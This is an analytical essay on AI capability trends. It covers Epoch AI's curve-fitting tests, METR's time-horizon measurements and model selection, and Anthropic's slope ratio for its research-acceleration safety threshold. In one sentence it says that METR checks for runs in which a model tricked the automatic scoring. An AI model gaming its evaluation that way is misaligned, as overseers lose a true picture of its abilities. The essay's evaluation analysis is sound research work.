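The four preparations are record models, named releases, the daily maximum (the best score carried forward) and daily interpolation. Epoch added interpolation because when the best score is carried forward, "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress".

To isolate this problem, suppose true ability rises by 10 points a year. Laboratories release a model at the start of each of the first three years, then one every quarter until the end of the third year. The table compares the average of each daily series with its average in the year before.

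| Scores | Series | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exact | Daily maximum | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.38 |
| All exact | Interpolated | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| First model 4 points too high | Daily maximum | 6.0 | 13.8 | 2.29 |
| First model 4 points too high | Interpolated | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| Last four models 2 points too high | Daily maximum | 10.0 | 15.3 | 1.53 |
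| Last four models 2 points too high | Interpolated | 10.0 | 11.8 | 1.18 |

Interpolation removes the false speed-up completely when scores are exact, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores. An early model with a lucky score still makes the first years look slow. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, which still raises the later scores if each later record is the best of more models.

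Interpolation can also give an early outlier more weight. On Epoch AI's list of non-reasoning records, with GPT-3.5 added, the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus make up about a third of the daily series, but the same period contributes only two of 11 points in a fit to the records.

### Eight curves

Epoch fitted these curves to every version of the data by least squares. Here y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the series, and the other letters are parameters estimated from the data.

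| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a change of speed |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one bend | A change of speed on one date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Parabola | y = a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by a fixed amount each year |
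| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Steady acceleration, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Speed rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The exponential curve on METR's logarithmic scale represents a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The test uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether the piecewise line includes a bend.

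### Judging the curves by their forecasts

A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff and measured its error on later scores, then repeated this, moving the cutoff forward by one observation each time. The earliest cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured the error for the next point and for all points within three, six, nine and 12 months. It chose the six-month window as the main test, as a compromise between forecasting far ahead and having enough data to check the forecasts.

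Epoch measured error as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. For record models and named releases, Epoch calculated it in two ways. One gives each release the same weight. The other interpolates the actual scores and gives each day the same weight, so that a month with many releases doesn't dominate.

The September 2026 ECI scores are enough for two such steps. The table shows the six-month RMSE in ECI points for three of the curves, fitted to record models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The first step forecasts the four records of late 2025. The second uses only records from before Epoch's report and forecasts the three set between then and early September: GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra (with Astra at 167).

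| Curve | Data to 30 June 2025 | Data to 16 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Parabola | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning split | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In the first step the split was clearly best. The straight line's forecasts were too low and the parabola's were too high. The ranking is the same if every day is weighted equally, with an error of 1.5 for the split and 4.8 and 4.3 for the other two. In the second step the parabola did as well as the split, and only the straight line did badly.

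The curves that do well over six months can give different forecasts for later dates. With data up to April 2026, the split forecasts an ECI of 182 at the end of 2027 and the parabola forecasts 203. For 10 November 2026 they forecast 167 and 174, and the record that month was about 173. That favours the parabola, but the comparison is imperfect. Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*, and the curves here use scores from the older method.

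Interpolation also creates a problem for this kind of test, because the values between two records depend on the later one. On 31 August 2024 the best available model scored 130.0, but the interpolated series is already at 135.7 because o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve days later. A forecast from that date would therefore start with most of the jump to reasoning models already in its data. Epoch describes no correction for this, so its results for record models and named releases are cleaner evidence about forecasting.

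To check how secure each ranking was, Epoch deleted one observation at a time from the release series, or a continuous block of 10% of the data from the daily series. It then put any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials in a "best-performing" set. With 20 observations or fewer, a curve has to beat the winner in only one trial to qualify. The standard is deliberately loose, and Epoch calls it an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

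Deleting single models also leaves closely related models in the data. If GPT-5 is deleted, for example, GPT-5 Pro keeps the line almost the same. In the daily ECI series, a 10% block covers about 150 days, so deleting one block can't remove all of GPT-4's 352-day lead.

### What Epoch found

The reasoning split was the best curve overall for the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as that of other models. On each of these measures, several other accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

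Refitting the split to the September scores shows how much the ECI result depends on how the data are prepared. The fits below start with GPT-3.5, use only models released before Epoch's report, and list records separately for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Slopes are in points a year.

| Preparation | Non-reasoning slope | Reasoning slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record models | 5.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
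| Named releases | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Daily maximum | 6.1 | 14.0 | 2.3 |
| Daily interpolation | 5.1 | 12.9 | 2.6 |

The row for named releases depends on which models count as main products. The reasoning models counted here are o1, o3, the standard GPT-5 versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude Opus models from Opus 4 onwards and the Gemini Pro models from 2.5 onwards. Their slope is lower than the records' slope partly because the list leaves out o1-mini at the start and OpenAI's Pro versions at the end.

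The ratio stays between 1.9 and 2.6, which supports Epoch's claim that the result doesn't depend on how the data were prepared. Interpolation gives the highest ratio, so the acceleration in this data isn't caused by more frequent releases.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line forecast it best. Epoch suggests, among other explanations, that the year of data from before reasoning models may be too short to show a break. Whether a year is enough depends on the noise. Suppose six models appear at equal intervals over one year, on a scale like the ECI. If their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the slope has a standard error of 1.8 points a year, and a change in slope from 6 to 14 points a year would be easy to see. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 4.8 and the same change could go unnoticed. The WeirdML result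 is therefore weak evidence that progress on those tasks stayed constant, but it shows that the acceleration hasn't appeared on every measure.

### How strong the evidence is

Epoch's design produces 24 rankings of the eight curves, since each measure has two release series, each judged in two ways, and two daily series, each judged in one. The rankings are far from independent, because the record models, the daily maximum and the interpolated series contain the same scores with different weights. Only the named releases bring in a different set of models. Epoch's conclusion is about leading models, and reweighting those models can't show whether it holds for the typical release.

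The forecasting comparison depends on few models. The split needs two reasoning records to fit a second line, and on the ECI the second, o1, came out in December 2024. Only nine more records followed before Epoch's report, seven of them from OpenAI, including o3 and o3-pro, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

The cross-validation also tests only part of the headline ratio. Every record since o1-mini has come from a reasoning model, so once the split has its second line, it uses only reasoning models to forecast new records. In June 2025, a straight line through the latest five records would have made the same forecast. The good forecasts are evidence that recent progress is faster than the average since 2022, but they don't test the slow pace before reasoning models, which is the other half of the ratio and depends heavily on GPT-4.

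The split also can't identify the cause of the change, though it does date it. Epoch notes that laboratories made several changes within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful answers), gave models more computing power when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning.

The three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

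### Criticism

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the shift towards tests that suit reasoning models may explain all three accelerations. Lewis reran Epoch's code and found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without Epoch's penalty on extreme values. A shift to steeper benchmarks could bend the index upwards even if ability rose steadily.

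Lewis then checks this explanation against the results of the four-way test. He treats WeirdML as a rough control because it is a single benchmark with a low slope. In the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30–40% lower than the newer tests' slopes. Lewis thinks this index bends less than the ECI, as he would expect from a smaller change in the tests, but admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

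He also calls the case far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, in which case the statistical model already accounts for it. The older ones may have low slopes only because most of the models tested on them scored close to 0% or 100%. He didn't refit the index to older and newer benchmarks separately. His argument weakens the claim that three measures confirm one another, but it doesn't show that progress was steady.

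A useful test would score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, so that test designers couldn't have responded to it. An acceleration that still appeared would be hard to attribute to new tests. But the newest models score near the top on many older benchmarks, which leaves few informative results.

Denain and Barry commented on drafts of Lewis's essay, although he says that this doesn't imply agreement. Lewis questions whether the distances between scores mean anything, and the Bayesian model that Epoch adopted in November doesn't seem aimed at that objection. Epoch's stated reasons for adopting it are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

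Two months before Epoch's report, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about METR's data. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons and found that growth had passed its inflection point, after which such a curve flattens. They also divided progress into base and reasoning capabilities that improve at separate rates, much as Epoch did, and argued that this model also implies an inflection point in the near future.

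Epoch's eight curves were poorly suited to detecting such a levelling-off. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can slow down, and each only once. The other six keep a constant speed or accelerate. METR's later estimates don't yet show a plateau, though. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, against 293 for Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. Estimates this long are very uncertain, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test them.

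## METR's time horizons and which models get measured

METR chooses which models to test, then fits its trend line only to those that set a record among the models tested. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its figures directly from METR, so Epoch's four-way test was also limited to the models METR had chosen.

### How METR chooses what to test

Testing one model usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff connect the model to software that lets it use tools, then adjust that setup on a small set of practice tasks. After the main runs, they check for any in which the model tricked the automatic scoring. METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as "a complete record of the most capable models". It prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of the risks of autonomous AI, and it tests some other models for research or out of curiosity.

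In September 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger tier of GPT-5.5, had set a record on Epoch's index that spring. Results can also arrive late. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, but METR didn't add it to the chart until 3 February 2026, so trend lines fitted to data downloaded in January left it out. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public, so the chart normally excludes unreleased models such as those covered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

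Gaps like these don't necessarily bias the trend. Leaving out a model that would have fallen on the trend line hardly changes the slope, but nobody can check where a model without a score would have fallen. Missing models near the end of the series matter most.

### Which of the tested models count

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted the trend by ordinary least squares:

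log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. It skipped some models because they were no longer available and others because they needed large changes to the tool setup. It also skipped models that were far behind the frontier when they were released, since they were unlikely to change the trend. That is reasonable for fitting a trend to record-setting models, but it leaves few ordinary models in the new data to compare them with.

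METR counted 17 records on the old task set and 11 on the new one. The table shows the published horizons in minutes, with record status based on the running maximum.

| Model | Release | Old task set | Record? | New task set | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | yes | 3.5 | yes |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 | yes | 3.6 | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | yes | about 5 | yes |
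| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 | yes | 60 | yes |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | yes | 121 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | no | 101 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 75 | no | – | – |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 109 | yes | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 114 | yes | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 138 | yes | 214 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 122 | no | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 173 | yes | – | – |
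| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | yes | 320 | yes |

Some of these records were set by very small margins. Claude Opus 4.1 beat Grok 4 by five minutes and held the lead for two days. On the new task set, GPT-4's November 2023 version counts as a record by a tenth of a minute, although its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dropped out of the January series because METR hadn't re-measured them.

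Three of the 14 re-measured models did not set a record. One is Claude Opus 4, and the other two appear to be Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, both released between GPT-4's November update and GPT-4o. On Epoch's index, those two models ended GPT-4's long lead. METR's and Epoch's trend lines therefore pass through different models in the months where Epoch found its break.

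### When the date decides

OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time Kwa and colleagues did their study, so they tested two stand-ins, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI described as equally capable. They gave the stand-ins the release dates of the retired models, which dates GPT-3.5 to 2022 and makes it a record. OpenAI released both stand-ins in the late summer of 2023, after GPT-4. If the study had used those dates, neither would be a record, and GPT-2 would be the only model from before GPT-4.

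The choice is reasonable, because the chart is supposed to show when an ability first became available, but it assumes that the stand-in is no better than the original. If later tuning made gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stronger, the 2022 point is too high and the long-run doubling time is too long. One early point can also matter in a related measure. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its doubling time becomes substantially longer when GPT-3.5 is left out, though the wider error bars still include the main estimate.

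Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day the laboratory first publicly announced it. Under that definition, o3's release date would be December 2024 instead of April 2025. That would put o3 before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it beats on both task sets, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would no longer have set a record.

### Three doubling times from one chart

METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time for each of three starting years. METR's counts and the table above together give the number of records in each window.

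| Models released since | Old task set (days) | Records | New task set (days) | Records | Growth per year, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 17 | 196 | 14 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 | 14 | 131 | 11 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 12 | 89 | 9 | 17-fold |

The estimate since 2019 is the same on both task sets largely because METR reused its old scores for the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These models account for about 70% of the summed squared distances from the average release date, so they largely determine the slope.

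A trend that starts in 2024 is much faster because it leaves out GPT-4 and the nearly flat year that followed. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the record on the new task set rose from 3.5 minutes to about 5, roughly half a doubling in 14 months. It then doubled about three and a half times in the next nine months. The same flat year has the largest effect on Epoch's comparison.

Kwa and colleagues had already run into this problem in an early version of their study, which covered two models from 2023 and seven from 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months. Using only the 2024 models gave about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they built a set of very short tasks to measure older models and lengthen the series.

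The new task set also makes the recent trend faster. It lowered the two GPT-4 scores by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster with the new set. The doubling time is 21% shorter, so the horizon grows 26% faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two task sets measure slightly different things.

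### All tested models, records and single companies

The old task set allows a rough comparison for 2025, since the table has ten models from that year. These are least-squares fits to their published horizons, in days per doubling:

| Models from 2025 in the fit | Number | Doubling time | Without Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 150 | 186 |
| Records only | 7 | 147 | 179 |
| Anthropic's models | 6 | 129 | 185 |
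| OpenAI's models | 3 | 246 | 246 |

The record-setting models alone give almost the same pace as all ten models, whereas on Epoch's index pooling could reverse the sign of the acceleration. The first selection explains much of this. Even the three models that set no record were close to the frontier, and the table leaves out weaker models that METR tested that year, such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The second selection removes few models when an organisation tests mainly strong ones.

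Limiting the estimate to one company's models changes it more. The time horizon of Anthropic's models seems to double almost twice as fast as that of OpenAI's, but about half of that difference comes from Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval on the old task set ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Without that model, Anthropic's doubling time is about the same as the whole group's. OpenAI's doubling time is based on three data points.

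### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results using every model in the new data, whether or not it set a record. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and lets ability follow one of four shapes over time: a straight line (steady exponential growth), a parabola, a power law or an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

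All four shapes fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. On average, models reach a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028 with the straight line, January 2028 with the power law and November 2027 with the parabola. With the S-shaped curve, they almost never reach it. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days for records since 2023, so including the few non-record models made no visible difference.

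A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that he expected only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period well. The analyst then added the older models. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, although the early models put a kink in the series that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. A line with a bend might have fitted better, but the analyst didn't try one.

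METR uses an exponential because, on models released up to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line through the raw horizons or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a reason not to forecast with an S-shaped curve, but it doesn't rule one out, which is consistent with the reanalysis.

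The analyst's claim that METR's horizons at 80% reliability were about ten times too long has held up less well. The analyst had thought the original method assumed tasks of average difficulty, but METR's researcher pointed out that it doesn't, and the analyst accepted the correction. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the analyst had treated tasks with guessed human times like tasks that people had actually completed.

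### What human time measures

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, allowing the relationship to curve. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. Their version predicts held-out results better than METR's.

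A small gain in ability therefore moves a model a long way through the flat region. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the new task set, the record time horizon rose from about 5 minutes (GPT-4o, May 2024) to 60 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025), doubling every 80 days. Over the next nine months it rose to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. About 70% of the doublings in the faster period were below 30 minutes, so the scale probably explains part of the 2024 acceleration. If so, the 89-day figure, whose measurement period starts in the flat region, overstates how fast ability grew.

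Nguyen and Fithian say that a jump within the flat region can't mean the same as a jump elsewhere, though they don't dispute the exponential growth.

Human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through to the final results, including failed human attempts and tasks that no person completed. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues had expected something like this, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction and leaves the slope mostly unchanged.

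The doubling time is robust to these changes, but none of them alters the models or dates. Changing only the starting year shortens it from 196 days to 89. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks are too short, and that could change the doubling time.

### Does the trend follow from the method?

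Some critics argue that METR's method would produce an exponential trend almost regardless of what models can do. The old task set had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, the range the frontier moved through in 2025. METR adds mostly models it expects to push the frontier. It also fits an S-shaped curve linking success to the logarithm of task length, so each extra task solved lengthens the horizon by a similar percentage. One critic recovered the trend from the models' overall success rates, without knowing which tasks they had solved.

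In an idealised task set, the exponential shape does come from the spacing of the tasks, combined with success rates that rise steadily. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings, and a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond. Each additional percentage point of success then adds 0.167 doublings to the horizon. A steady gain of 11 points a year gives a doubling time of about 196 days, and a gain of 25 points gives about 89 days.

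The steady rise doesn't come from the method, however. A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered that many different curves give the same exponential because the tasks are spread roughly logarithmically, models' raw scores improve at a roughly constant rate, and models find longer tasks harder. Another reply was that the trend depends on *when* a model solves the next task. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian emphasise, so a year without better models would appear as a flat line. METR's own series is flat from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

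The criticism is stronger when it is about the tasks. If laboratories train on the kinds of task that METR uses, the time horizon can grow quickly without an equal gain in other work. That would narrow the range of work the measured acceleration applies to, without making the measurement false.

### Above 16 hours

The idealised task set also shows why the measure fails for models with long horizons. A model with a 12-hour horizon would solve 92% of the tasks and one with a 16-hour horizon 95%, a difference of about six tasks out of 228. METR's real set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and people have completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

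Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which steepened the trend. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The record horizon rose by about six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so the penalty probably steepened the trend since 2024 by around 5%.

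METR (2026) then tested how far other reasonable choices would move the estimate of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest at the time:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | falls to 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks whose text is public | falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different success curve | falls by up to 35% |
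| Correct for noise in the human times | falls by roughly 25–40% |

The first result is odd because strictly better performance gives a shorter horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) notes a similar effect at other reliability levels. Because the fit has only two parameters, a model that does better on tasks at its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

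The second result comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. The difference between 12 hours and just over 7 is about three quarters of a doubling, or nine weeks of progress at the 89-day rate. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices, and its intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction.

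Analysts have no good way to handle models whose time horizons exceed 16 hours. Recording them all at 16 hours would flatten the trend line and look like a slowdown, while leaving them out would end the series before the newest releases. Either way, the trend is least informative about the most recent months, the period for which people most want to know whether progress is speeding up.

METR has responded by measuring models on other tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new set of evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success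 depends on judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but they also change what the horizon measures. The January expansion alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A line that joins old horizons to new ones could therefore bend where the task sets meet, even if the models improved at a constant rate.

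## Anthropic's slope ratio for its own models

In April 2026 Anthropic began publishing a slope ratio for its own models in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the abilities and risks of a model available only to selected partners. Anthropic can test every model it trains, so its trend line has none of the gaps in METR's. But one company's models set few records, and the newest record can determine the slope.

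Anthropic uses the ratio as a safety check. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. A ratio of 2 would match that speed, but a model crosses the threshold only if AI caused the acceleration.

### How Anthropic calculates the ratio

Anthropic starts from the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. It treats each setting of a model, such as high or low effort, as a separate model and keeps only the setting with the highest score. It then drops every model that didn't raise the company's own record, fits a line with one bend to the remaining models, and calculates the slope ratio.

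Epoch searched for the best date for the bend, while Anthropic places it at each of the three models before the newest one and reports the range of ratios. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic had only eight record models, but it argues that their trend had been steady enough for a real departure to show.

As on Epoch's index, a model tested in more settings has an advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 added an effort level called "xhigh", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The effect is small. If the settings are equally good and their scores have independent noise of 1.5 points, going from three settings to four raises the best score by about a quarter of a point on average.

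### From 1.86 to 4.3

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, gives the slopes behind both ends of the range, in AECI points a year:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

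The slopes before the break are nearly the same, so the difference comes from the slopes after it. Opus 4.5 came out four and a half months before Mythos Preview. At the earlier slope of 15.5 points a year, the frontier would have gained 5.7 points in that time, but it gained 10.6, a slope of 28.8. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. At the earlier slope of 15.7 points a year, the frontier would have gained 2.6 points, but it gained 11.3, a slope of 67.4.

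With the bend at Opus 4.5, two later models share the second segment, and the line is a compromise between them. With the bend at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model and the line passes exactly through its score. The ratio then depends on three numbers:

ratio = 1 + d / (b × Δt)

Here d is the distance of the last model above the old trend line, b is the slope of that line, and Δt is the time in years between the break and the last model. Each point of d raises the slope ratio more when Δt is shorter.

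Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts the old slope at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line. Mythos Preview came out 61 days (0.167 years) after Opus 4.6, so the formula gives a ratio of 3.6, compared with 4.3 for the same breakpoint in the earlier card. The old slope fell from 15.7 to 13.6 between the two cards, which were published nine days apart. Only models up to Opus 4.6 affect that slope in this fit, so Anthropic must have changed some of the scores, dates or models.

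In the next table, one input changes at a time. The interval for Mythos Preview comes from a later card, which gives the model a score of 158.9 with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8.

| Last model in the fit | Ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 5.8 points above the line | 3.6 |
| Its score at the lower end of the interval | 2.4 |
| Its score at the upper end of the interval | 5.3 |
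| Same score, announced two months later | 1.8 |
| Same score, dated to its first internal use on 24 February | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.7 in place of Mythos Preview | 1.4 |

The ratio depends as much on the date assigned to a model as on its score. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. Using that date gives a ratio of 11.4, which is too high because the early version was probably weaker and Opus 4.6 must also have been in internal use before its release. But if Anthropic had announced the same model in June, the ratio based on announcement dates would have been half as large. Even Opus 4.7, which Anthropic describes as on trend, gives a ratio of 1.4, because scoring one point above the trend line raises the slope a lot over only ten weeks.

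### Opus 4.7 and the one-way effect of the rule

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic put it about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the error bars. Opus 4.7 appears on the company's chart, but Anthropic left it out of the ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so set no record. The published range stayed at 1.86 to 4.3.

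Under this rule, only a model above the old trend could enter the fit until early September 2026, because the old trend, at 13.6 points a year, takes about five months to gain 5.8 points. During that time, a slowdown to the old pace would affect the ratio only through the absence of new records.

To include more than one model after the break, we can hold the old line fixed and choose the second slope by least squares:

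slope after = b + Σ(u × d) / Σ(u²)

Here u is each model's time since the break, in years. With both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in the fit, the ratio is 2.3 instead of 3.6.

The order of the two announcements also mattered. If Opus 4.7 had come first, with both models' abilities unchanged, it would almost certainly have set a record, because its score was about 3.6 points above the trend line's value on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Anthropic would then have included it, and the ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 would have been about 2.4.

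### Whether a smaller model should count

The main argument for leaving out Opus 4.7 is that Anthropic wants to know how fast its best model is improving. Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus models, according to leaked information cited in the newsletter article. If so, a smaller model released a week later is weak evidence of what the company's largest training run could achieve. The rule also suits a risk assessment because, by the logic described in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, a weaker model shouldn't cross the threshold if Mythos Preview doesn't.

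However, the models in the old trend are smaller too. If Anthropic moved to a larger tier in April 2026, the fit compares Opus-sized models before the break with a bigger model after it. The mix of models then changes at the break, and a similar change bends a line fitted through all released models. A new tier can raise the frontier once without making it rise faster afterwards. Opus 4.7 is the best available evidence of how much Anthropic was improving at a given size.

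Mythos Preview is the right data point for assessing the danger posed by the best model, and Opus 4.7 adds nothing. A separate line for each tier would better measure the speed of research at Anthropic, though the larger tier had only one model in April.

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview was already speeding up research. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 only 51 days after staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 must have been done before they had access. The newsletter article draws the same conclusion.

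### The measure in later system cards

Anthropic kept reporting the AECI, but it didn't publish a new range of ratios with each model:

| Model (2026) | AECI | 95% interval | Evaluations used | In the ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (spring) | 155.5 | – | 11 | no |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 (June) | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 | no |

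Scores from different cards are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic re-estimates the whole index each time. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used at earlier launches. On that smaller set, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3. Opus 4.8 scored between them, so the ratios didn't change.

Mythos 5 was the first model added to the fit after Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) scored it at 161.3 points, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, and found that it was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. The company argued that if gains from AI were feeding into each new model, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend. It concluded that the old trend had continued after a one-time upward shift.

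The numbers fit that reading. The frontier gained 2.4 points in the 63 days between the two announcements, or 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. But two scores taken nine weeks apart give only a rough estimate of the slope. If their errors are independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 15 points a year. A continued pace of 67.4 points a year is therefore very unlikely, but 28.8 is only one standard error above the estimate.

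The June card contains no new slope ratio. In April, Anthropic drew three bent lines on its chart and printed the ratios in the legend. From June, it drew one straight line through the records before Mythos Preview and described how far newer models were above it. This shows a one-time jump more clearly than a bent line does.

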